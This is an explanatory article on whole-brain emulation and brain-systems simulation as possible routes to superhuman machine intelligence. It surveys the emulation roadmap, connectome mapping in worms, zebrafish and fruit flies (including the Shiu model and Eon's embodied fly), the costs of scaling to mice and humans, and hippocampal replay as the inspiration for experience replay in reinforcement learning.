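# Whole-brain emulation and brain-systems simulation as routes to superhuman machine intelligence, and whether an emulated brain would work

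## What it means to emulate a brain or to simulate its systems

Whole-brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. Its builders would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model and run the model, which would then behave as the original did and for the same reasons. In brain-systems simulation, researchers instead work out what each of the brain's subsystems does (memory, vision, action selection and so on), model each one, and join the models into a single working system, without copying any individual brain.

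Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, trace the idea of emulation to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts without any break in consciousness. The first careful technical analysis came sixty years later, when Ralph Merkle predicted that a full map of the cell connections in something as large as a human brain was only a few decades away. Sandberg and Bostrom's report, usually known as "the roadmap", grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford and supplied much of the vocabulary researchers still use.

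### The parts of a brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across a neuron's membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along the cell's output fibre. Spikes all look much alike, so a sensory neuron conveys the strength of a stimulus by how often it fires. Recorded neurons in the human cortex typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at baseline, and ten or twenty times a second or more when a task engages them.

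One of the simplest models of this process, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, needs a single equation:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here u is the membrane voltage, u_rest its resting value, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and τ a constant that sets how fast the voltage changes. The term with u_rest makes the voltage leak back towards rest, while R · I drives it away. When u reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. The model leaves out everything else about the cell, including its shape and the ion channels that produce the spike.

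A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Excitatory signals make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory signals make it less likely. A brain needs both. With too little inhibition, firing can spread out of control, as in an epileptic seizure, and with too much, the network stops firing. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

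Plasticity is the way activity changes neurons and their connections. Many synapses briefly strengthen or weaken after a burst of spikes. Long-term memory depends on slower changes, which take minutes or hours to set in and can last for years. Neurons also grow new connections and prune old ones, especially in young brains.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, alter how neurons respond instead of passing a particular message from one cell to the next. Some drift through the fluid between cells and act well beyond the synapse that released them. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 neuromodulators, compared with about ten major neurotransmitters. They thought an emulation would probably have to include all the neuromodulators' interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness.

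A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and through how many synapses. Biologists completed the first one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A connectome describes the brain's lasting structure but leaves out its momentary voltages, chemical concentrations and firing. A map made with an electron microscope also contains very little about which molecules are at each synapse.

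### Emulation and simulation

Programmers use the word "emulator" for software that lets one computer behave as another by reproducing its low-level workings. Sandberg and Bostrom carry the word over to brains. In their usage a simulation mimics a system's outward results, whereas an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description. They also give the distinction a formal version. Take a system S whose state x changes by a rule f under inputs I, and which produces outputs O by a rule g:

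x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system T, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, simulates S if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs from the same starting state, within some tolerance. T emulates S if, in addition, F is identical to f under a one-to-one mapping between the states of T and the states of S. This extra condition excludes a machine whose output rule produces the right answers from a quite different internal mechanism.

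No brain model could meet the strict standard for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the outputs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, which keeps the emulation within the range of what the original might have done. An emulation can thus diverge from the person whose brain was scanned without malfunctioning. It malfunctions if it fails to sustain the activity, thought or behaviour that a healthy brain of the same kind would show.

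Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a diary. Suppose that someone trains a large language model on everything one person has written in a diary. The model picks up the statistical patterns of the text, and it can imitate the author's style and opinions convincingly. Ask it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, and it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the author's brain would reach the memory through the trace that stores it, or report that there was none. (The contrast is a little too clean, since people invent childhood memories too, and a faithful emulation would invent them as its original did.)

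The language model fails because a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the writer's brain. Even a much fuller record would not contain enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime's recording of a person's experiences and actions would contain under 2 × 10^14 bits, and that the brain has 10^14 or more synaptic strengths. The recording would therefore provide at most two bits per synapse, and it would also have to specify which neurons each synapse connects.

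Both definitions depend on the phrase "at a chosen level". Software that emulates an old computer reproduces its processor and memory but ignores the electrons in its transistors, because detail below a certain scale makes no difference to what the machine computes. Whether brains have such a cut-off, and where it lies, is an empirical question. The roadmap lists eleven levels, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions, and most participants in the 2007 workshop thought the cut-off probably lay in the middle of the range, between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no cut-off exists. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question as open, but they specify that "whole" requires at least 90 per cent of a brain's neurons, and they list the minimum properties a model must have to count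 as an emulation.

Outside these two works, "simulation" is used more loosely. Neuroscientists apply it to almost any running model of brain tissue, including models carefully built to reproduce causes, and Zanichelli and colleagues also title a chapter "Simulating Brains". Brain-systems simulation has the narrower meaning of modelling what the brain's subsystems do and joining the models, without copying any particular person. The joined system has to work, but it doesn't have to match the outputs of a particular brain, so it is not a simulation in the roadmap's formal sense.

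The two routes also call for different knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. Emulation mostly requires the first kind of knowledge. If rhythmic, synchronised firing binds the features of an object into one percept, for example, a correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if its builders had never heard of it. They would still need some grasp of function to decide which data to collect and to test the result. A team simulating brain systems can ignore most individual cells, but it has to know what each system does, such as what the hippocampus contributes to memory. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that people who reached a high-level understanding of the brain could probably use it to build artificial intelligence directly, and brain-systems simulation is one way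 of trying to do so.

### The ladder of success

"Emulating a brain" can mean several achievements of very unequal difficulty, which the roadmap arranges as a ladder.

| Rung | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of an entire brain |
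| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
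| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell it from the original person |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Rungs 1a to 2 are collections of data, and rung 3 is the first that involves a running model. A rung 3 model that produces the slow waves of deep sleep may still be unable to think. The worry that an emulated brain would malfunction applies from rung 3 upwards and is most serious at rung 4, where the model has to behave and learn like a healthy member of its species.

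Rung 4 matters most for machine intelligence, because a model with the full human capacity to learn could be taught, and its value as a thinker would not depend on whose memories it started with. Rung 5 would save time, since a copy of a trained engineer already knows engineering. Someone who hopes to survive death as an emulation needs at least rung 5 and really wants 6c, presumably with 6b as well, because few people would regard a copy without conscious experience as a way of living on. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set the three top rungs aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and they leave open how far success at rungs 4 and 5 would also achieve them.

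Superhuman machine intelligence means a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify, and neither does a perfect emulation of a brilliant mathematician running at ordinary speed. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) call the step from emulation to superintelligence inevitable because an upload would have infallible memory and would do in a fraction of a second what takes a person hours. Emulation alone guarantees neither advantage. An emulated brain would forget as a biological brain does unless someone altered it, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than the original if computing power is the bottleneck. Making a working emulation superhuman takes further steps, each of which needs its own argument.

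Developers built the strongest AI systems of 2026 by training large artificial neural networks on enormous quantities of text, code and other data, rather than by emulating a brain or simulating its systems. The units in these networks resemble biological neurons only loosely.

### Three kinds of emulated brain

People who argue about whether an emulated brain would work often don't specify which brain they mean. They could mean at least three, and a serious objection to one may not apply to another.

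A copy of an adult brain is an emulation made from a scan of one mature individual. The copy includes whatever childhood, schooling and ordinary use did to the original's synapses, provided that the scan captured it. The problems are therefore gaps in the scan and the missing running state. The claim that a brain has to develop before it can work is not by itself an objection to this kind of copy, because the original did develop.

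A brain assembled from average data is a model of a mature brain built from measurements of many individuals and from statistical rules, so it matches no individual's brain. The largest models to date are close to this type. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, by Yamazaki and colleagues, which used bell-shaped probability curves to determine which cells connect. They also describe the "Digital Twin Brain" of Lu and colleagues, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Lu's team used brain imaging to set the odds of a connection between any two three-millimetre blocks of tissue, then tuned the model until its activity resembled the signals from a brain scanner. The correlation reached 0.75 across the cortex. This is a respectable fit, but a scanner signal pools the activity of a great many neurons, so the fit shows little about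 whether any one simulated neuron behaves correctly.

Sandberg and Bostrom write that an organism model built from species data "would not be a true emulation", because it derives from no individual. It still belongs in the discussion because it is meant to produce thought from modelled neurons. It could in principle reach rung 4, which is defined by what a model does, not by where its data came from. It is also the most vulnerable of the three to arguments from development. Its connections are drawn from a probability curve, so even if every average is right, they lack the mutual adjustment that synapses in a living brain develop over years of activity.

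An emulation of an immature brain starts at an infant or earlier stage and develops while it runs. It acquires the history it needs this way, but its builders must model growth as well as activity. The amount of growth depends on the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons at roughly 10,000 in a fruit-fly larva and 130,000 to 140,000 in the adult fly, so an emulation that began with the larva would have to add more than nine-tenths of its final neurons. A human brain reaches its peak volume only in the third or fourth decade of life. An emulated infant would need rules for how connections form and disappear, along with a body and surroundings, real or simulated, that supplied the right input at the right age. At biological speed, it would also need some twenty years to grow up.

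## Whole-brain emulation: the method and how far it has got

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, a record of how its neurons behave in the living animal, and software that turns the two into a running model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly towards that goal. Researchers have got furthest with the fruit fly, but even the fly models rest on many assumptions.

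### From a living animal to a running model

The work starts with recording neural activity. The usual method for large numbers of cells is calcium imaging, in which researchers give an animal's neurons a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, then film the brain through a microscope. They can follow tens of thousands of neurons this way, or about a million in the cortex of a mouse. Most of these films run at 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to separate the spikes of many kinds of neuron. Electrodes register spikes to the millisecond, but only from hundreds or a few thousand cells. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and a session typically lasts minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped. Modellers therefore have to assume that a slow signal from some of the cells, recorded briefly and in rather unnatural conditions,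 represents how the brain works in general.

Recordings show which neurons are active together, but not which neurons drive which. To find that out, researchers use optogenetics. They give chosen neurons light-sensitive proteins, switch those neurons on or off with a laser, and observe how the rest of the brain or the animal responds.

Mapping a brain's structure requires killing the animal. Technicians fix the brain chemically and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick. This destroys the brain's running state, so the model has to start from some other state. Ideally, a team would record a brain's activity and then slice that same brain, but such paired datasets are exceptionally rare. Most models combine one animal's wiring with measurements from others, assuming that the animals are alike in the ways that matter.

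The technicians then image every slice, nearly always with an electron microscope. The images show single synapses but often don't show gap junctions, the channels through which some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours. In expansion microscopy, a newer alternative, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which lets a light microscope show detail down to about 20 nanometres. The method also preserves labels on particular proteins, so it could supply the molecular information that electron microscopy leaves out.

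The next step is tracing, in which software follows each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. In 2018, a team working on the adult fly brain needed 11.2 person-hours for each neuron. FlyWire, the project that produced the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, cut this to 19 minutes, though the whole job took 33 person-years of proofreading. The result is a count of the synapses between each pair of neurons. Any error the proofreaders miss goes into the model as if it were real wiring.

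*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists some of what the count leaves out: the strength and delay of each synapse, the current it transfers, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Modellers usually assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. They take electrical constants from the few cells that physiologists have measured, sometimes in other species, and tune the remaining values until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Several sets of values may fit the same recordings, so a good fit doesn't prove that the values are right.

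Finally, the modellers run the program and connect it to a simulated or robotic body. They need to specify how strongly a given taste or touch excites each sensory neuron, and how the firing of output neurons becomes movement. Physiologists have measured few of these conversions, so modellers set the rest by hand or by training.

### Choosing the level of detail

A point-neuron model, such as leaky integrate-and-fire, represents the whole cell with a single voltage. A compartmental model divides the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, so it matters where on the cell an input arrives. A molecular model would also track receptors, enzymes and diffusing neuromodulators.

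More detailed neuron models require more computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second, a range that covers point neurons and neurons with five compartments. Measurement is the larger problem, because a compartmental model has many more values to fill in, and modellers have to guess any that nobody has measured.

For their definition of a minimal brain emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues set requirements on seven scales, which run from pure simulation to full emulation.

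| Feature | Pure simulation | Intermediate levels | Most detailed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Statistical rules drawn from biology | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Extent | Small circuit | One or more brain areas; then roughly the whole brain | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory; then subclasses | Diverse, possibly including cells other than neurons |
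| Plasticity | None | Short-term changes; then lasting ones that depend on spike timing | Connections that grow and disappear |
| Neuron model | No biological neuron model | Units with a firing rate; then point neurons | Compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | One system; then several | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Slower than spikes; then matched to spikes | Microseconds or faster |

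A model that meets the requirements is only a candidate, because how closely it matches the real brain is measured separately. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on a longer list of ten features. None scored highly on all ten, and some features were absent from every model.

### Whether a connectome would reproduce a mind

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that copying someone's connectome would reproduce their personality, intelligence and conscious experience. The connectome omits serotonin, dopamine and the neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules that neurons release as signals). These substances can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence an entire circuit. In the worm *C. elegans*, they can influence every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering any connections. Mandelbaum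 finds it implausible that chemistry could change the basic function of every neuron without affecting the mind.

On his account, people who accept this evidence have two options. They can hold that a mind consists of functions, some of which operate below the level of whole cells. Emulation would then remain possible in principle, but it would need far more data, perhaps down to individual molecules, and would lose much of its appeal as a way to copy a brain without first understanding it. Or they can adopt the biological theory of consciousness, defended by the philosopher Ned Block, according to which experience depends on the particular biological machinery that produces it.

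One of Block's arguments for the theory uses an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If the experimenter then points to a row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a pointer, they can report only three or four of the twelve letters. Block infers that they experienced all twelve, and that being conscious of something therefore isn't the same as having it available to report. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of the few live theories of consciousness, not that it is true. If it is true, an emulation running on ordinary computer hardware would have no experiences, however accurate the copy.

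Mandelbaum thinks that if an emulation felt nothing, this would also threaten the route to superintelligence. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might want nothing and never start working on a problem.

The chemical evidence is strong against a model made of wiring alone. It is much weaker against whole-brain emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom describe it, since they already expected to include neuromodulators, and tracking the concentrations of a few hundred substances requires far less detail than copying a brain molecule by molecule. The argument about motivation is weaker still. Hunger makes an animal eat through hormones, neurons and muscles, and an emulation that reproduced those causes would look for food whether or not it felt hungry. Mandelbaum could reply that this isn't real desire, but that would matter little to someone who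 wants an engineering problem solved.

### The worm and the larval zebrafish

The figures below come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped or imaged at synaptic resolution | Neurons recorded together | Furthest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | About ten animals | About half | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; proofreading under way | About 80%, at roughly one frame a second | A circuit that controls eye position; a swimming robot |
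| Adult fruit fly | 130,000–140,000 in the brain | Complete brain; complete central nervous system | Most of the brain's volume, but often without separating single cells | Whole-brain models of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 100 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | Pieces of cortex with inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in hospital patients | Human-scale networks with statistical wiring |

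Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, after 15 years of tracing by hand, but nobody has fully emulated the worm yet. The map was a composite of five animals, and later work has shown that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Physiologists have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, and none of the models includes any of the more than 300 neuropeptides that its genome encodes.

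The most integrated worm model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. Its 136 neurons have compartments less than two micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel, and they drive a body with 96 muscles through simulated fluid. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical, as a real one does. Much of the model's detail is fitted, however. Zhao's team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings, estimated the others by grouping similar cells, and chose synapse values that reproduced the recorded pattern of activity.

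Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling any biophysics. Their networks predicted the worms' activity about 20 seconds ahead at best. The team's scaling curve implies that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The larval zebrafish is transparent, so its brain activity is easier to film than any other vertebrate's. The ZAPBench dataset records the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish over two hours. The ZAPBench team is now mapping the same fish's connectome, which would give modellers both activity and wiring data from one animal, a combination they usually lack. Vishwanathan and colleagues have mapped about 3,000 neurons from the brainstem of another fish and used the map to build a simple model of how the brain holds the eyes in position. The model correctly predicted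 how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This is good evidence that a wiring map from one individual can predict neural activity in others, at least for a small, well-studied circuit.

### The fruit fly

FlyWire's map made it possible to model almost an entire adult brain from its actual connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did so with 127,400 point neurons and three rules:

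dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ, each time neuron j fires

Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, and gᵢ is the synaptic input it has recently received. A spike from neuron j adds wⱼᵢ to that input after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows it more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45 millivolts, then resets and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

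The weight wⱼᵢ is the number of synapses from j to i, multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, and by −1 if neuron j is inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike to it at the same moment. The 0.275 is the only number Shiu's team tuned. They set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's proboscis (feeding tube), at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They took the other constants from earlier studies of flies. To classify neurons as excitatory or inhibitory, they used another group's software, which predicts neurotransmitters from the electron-microscope images.

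Without input, no neuron in the model fires, because the team set every neuron's baseline firing rate to zero. For each experiment they fed random spikes at a chosen average rate into a set of sensory neurons, ran the model for one simulated second, and repeated the run 30 times. Sugar-sensing neurons firing at 10 spikes a second activated 45 neurons, and at 200 spikes a second they activated 455. MN9 fired in every run with sugar input at 100 spikes a second. This result depends on the fly's particular wiring, since MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations when the team shuffled the connection weights at random, keeping the same overall distribution.

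Shiu and colleagues then compared the model with live flies. In the largest test, they took 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region and used light to switch on each type in turn. The model predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 of them did. So did four types that the model predicted would not. The model was thus right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, which is probably the source of the 95 per cent accuracy quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. That figure overstates the model's predictive ability, because most of the types don't move the proboscis, and predicting that none would move it would have been right 87 per cent of the time. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that did move it.

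Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent if the large test is left out. Some of the correct predictions were discoveries. Biologists had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, known as Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though without overriding a strong taste of sugar, and live flies behaved as predicted. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same downstream cell, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would activate that cell strongly, which could not have been inferred from the synapse counts alone, and recordings confirmed it.

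The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would have no effect on the proboscis. Phantom is thought to work by inhibiting another inhibitory cell, but the model's neurons are silent to begin with, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also underestimated Usnea, a cell type that matters for feeding. When the team blocked a gene in Usnea cells that is needed to make neuropeptides, feeding suffered much as it did when they silenced the cells. This suggests that Usnea works partly through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

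The model's results also depend heavily on the assumption that glutamate is always inhibitory, though in flies it can excite or inhibit neurons. When the team made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the large test rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

The model has 127,400 neurons, at least 91 per cent of the fly's brain, which puts it above the 90 per cent threshold for a "whole" brain. It is near the top of Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for connections but at the bottom of those for plasticity and neuromodulation, because it cannot learn and its dopamine neurons act as ordinary excitatory ones. Shiu and colleagues think its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

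#### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly following taste cues towards food, stopping to clean off virtual dust, then walking on and eating. Reports such as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* spread the company's claim widely.

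Eon's team assembled the fly mostly from published parts. The brain is Shiu's model, joined to a separate model of the visual system. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds the software converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, and uses the activity of a few output neurons to move the body. Two pairs of output neurons steer the fly, another type sets its forward speed, others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.

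Programs trained to imitate real flies move the legs, while the brain model's output sets when the fly walks, how fast and in which direction. Eon Systems compares this to knowing the positions of a car's steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from brain to body, so the fly in the video uses a very small fraction of those signals. The team set by hand how strongly the chosen signals affect movement, and they describe the visual input as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely influences what the fly does. They also say the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

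The video adds little to the evidence for the brain model. Shiu and colleagues had already tested the model on feeding and grooming, without a body, and checked the results against real flies. The realistic walking is no evidence for the model, because the same programs would produce equally realistic walking for any controller that sent them suitable commands.

#### The male fly's nervous system

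FlyWire's map covers only the brain. A later map from the Janelia research campus, made with help from Google, covers a male fly's entire central nervous system, about 166,000 neurons. About 33,000 of them are in the ventral nerve cord, which corresponds roughly to the human spinal cord. Zanichelli and colleagues listed the map in 2025. By September 2026, its release had prompted many amateur demonstrations of "fly brains" playing the video games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber.

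Mineault looked for the source code behind these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those he could check do not run all the way from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it had been overtrained on a single track, didn't carry over to others and made little use of what it "saw". In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself with the methods used to train artificial neural networks. A system that can be adjusted this much can learn a game with almost any network inside it, so we learn little about the fly from its success.

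He does think the nerve cord could transform simulation. It contains circuits that connect the brain's commands to the muscles, and Eon's team had to replace those circuits with trained programs. Getting an intact connectome to run the full loop is still a research problem.

### Mouse and human

The largest densely mapped volume of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, from the temporal cortex, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the human brain as 0.00007 per cent in their text and 0.000001 per cent in a table. The figure in the text is right, because it corresponds to a brain of about 1.4 litres, while the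 one in the table would require a brain of 100 litres.

Cost is one obstacle to mapping larger brains. The estimated cost per neuron, from preparing and slicing the tissue to proofreading, was $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map and about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost around $10 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The actual cost would currently be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate than those of a fish larva, although better software keeps lowering it.

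Storing the images is also a problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than two thousand times as much. The best compression methods shrink such files by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave 16 to 22 exabytes for a human brain.

Running the model looks easier. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A leading graphics chip can calculate that fast but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be spread over four to seven chips. If a human neuron needs no more computation or memory than a mouse neuron, a human brain would take between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, or roughly 4,500 to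 9,000 such chips. These figures leave out the traffic between chips, which along with memory is now the main bottleneck. They also assume at most five compartments per neuron, and are far too low if emulation requires molecular detail.

Recording neural activity is the hardest part. A chemically fixed brain can be stored for years before imaging, but physical limits make it unlikely that anyone will soon record every neuron in a living mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to study small animals to learn how structure determines function, and then to infer the behaviour of mammalian neurons from their shape, wiring and molecules. Nobody has yet shown that such inferences work.

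The size of a simulation can make it seem more complete than it is. Modellers have built pieces of mammalian cortex from biophysically detailed neurons, but used an algorithm to infer the connections. Others have run networks as large as a human brain on supercomputers, mainly to test whether the computers could handle them. The Digital Twin Brain has as many neurons as a human brain but only about 560 synapses for each, less than half the lowest estimate for a real brain. Its connections are assigned statistically because nobody knows which neurons connect to which in a living person. Shiu's shuffling test suggests how much the exact connections can matter. The shuffled fly brain had the same number of neurons and spread of connection strengths as the correct one, but it failed to respond to sugar 99 times out of 100.

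## Brain-systems simulation: modelling the parts and joining them

Brain-systems simulation depends on knowing what each of the brain's systems does and how it does it. In *Vision* (1982), the MIT neuroscientist David Marr held that a full account of any information-processing machine describes it at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine works out and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it follows, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

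Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition. It can represent numbers in decimal or binary, with different steps for each, and either procedure can run on gears or transistors. Brain-systems simulation copies the brain's computation and, at least roughly, its algorithm, but it can use different hardware.

In 2010, the year he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis proposed this as an explicit alternative to copying brains. According to The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he had taken a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience to look for the brain's algorithms, and had little interest in how neurons and synapses carry them out. Brains work under constraints that silicon doesn't share, so he expected the machine version to look quite different. He thought projects modelling neurons were at least 50 years from general intelligence.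 He saw the main gap as the step from perception to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He planned to use brain imaging and recordings from single cells to find out how the brain takes that step, and then to program it.

In 2026 Hassabis told a Stanford audience that the "broad arcs" of DeepMind's original plan had gone "unbelievably well" (McDowell 2026). That plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, so its progress isn't evidence that the neuroscience was responsible. Today's large AI models can explain what a city is, but they learned to do so from text and images, without anyone first finding the brain's algorithm for it.

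### The hippocampus and replay

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, is one of the brain systems that researchers understand best. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of it from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hardly form any lasting memories of events, but he kept many of his older memories and still improved at new manual skills with practice. Cases like his suggest that the hippocampus stores an event after a single exposure, so that a fragment of the memory can later bring back the whole.

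A classic model of the algorithm concerns CA3, a region of the hippocampus whose neurons excite one another. Let xᵢ be +1 if neuron i is active and −1 if it is silent, and let wᵢⱼ be the strength of the connection between neurons i and j. The network stores a pattern with one rule and recalls it with another:

wᵢⱼ → wᵢⱼ + xᵢxⱼ

xᵢ → sign(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ)

The storage rule strengthens the connection between any two neurons that are in the same state during the event. If part of the pattern later becomes active, the recall rule switches on the rest. With random patterns, such a network can hold only about 0.14 patterns per neuron before recall breaks down, and similar memories interfere with each other at lower loads. In many models, the dentate gyrus, which feeds into CA3, reduces this interference by giving similar events less similar patterns.

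A network that stores events quickly, by changing a lot after each one, tends to overwrite what it has already learned. To extract general patterns, a network has to learn slowly from many mixed examples. In 1995 the neuroscientists James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves this problem with two systems, a hippocampus that stores events quickly and reactivates them later, and a cortex that learns gradually from the repetitions. A year earlier, Matthew Wilson and McNaughton had found that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept.

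Replay also became useful in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. A common method updates an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much future reward will follow from taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) → Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available there, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the change. The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the program's earlier estimate of future reward and its updated estimate after this step. If a program learns only from its latest step, it adjusts too much to the current part of the game and uses each experience only once. With experience replay, it stores past steps and repeats the update on randomly chosen ones.

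DeepMind's Atari-playing program, described in *Nature* in 2015, learned 49 games this way from the screen image and the score. When the team turned replay off, scores fell by more than half on all five games they tested.

| Marr's level | In the hippocampus | In the Atari program |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Keep single experiences for slower learning later | The same |
| Algorithm | Reactivate stored patterns during rest and sleep, often in their original order | Draw stored steps at random |
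| Hardware | Neurons with adjustable synapses | A list in computer memory |

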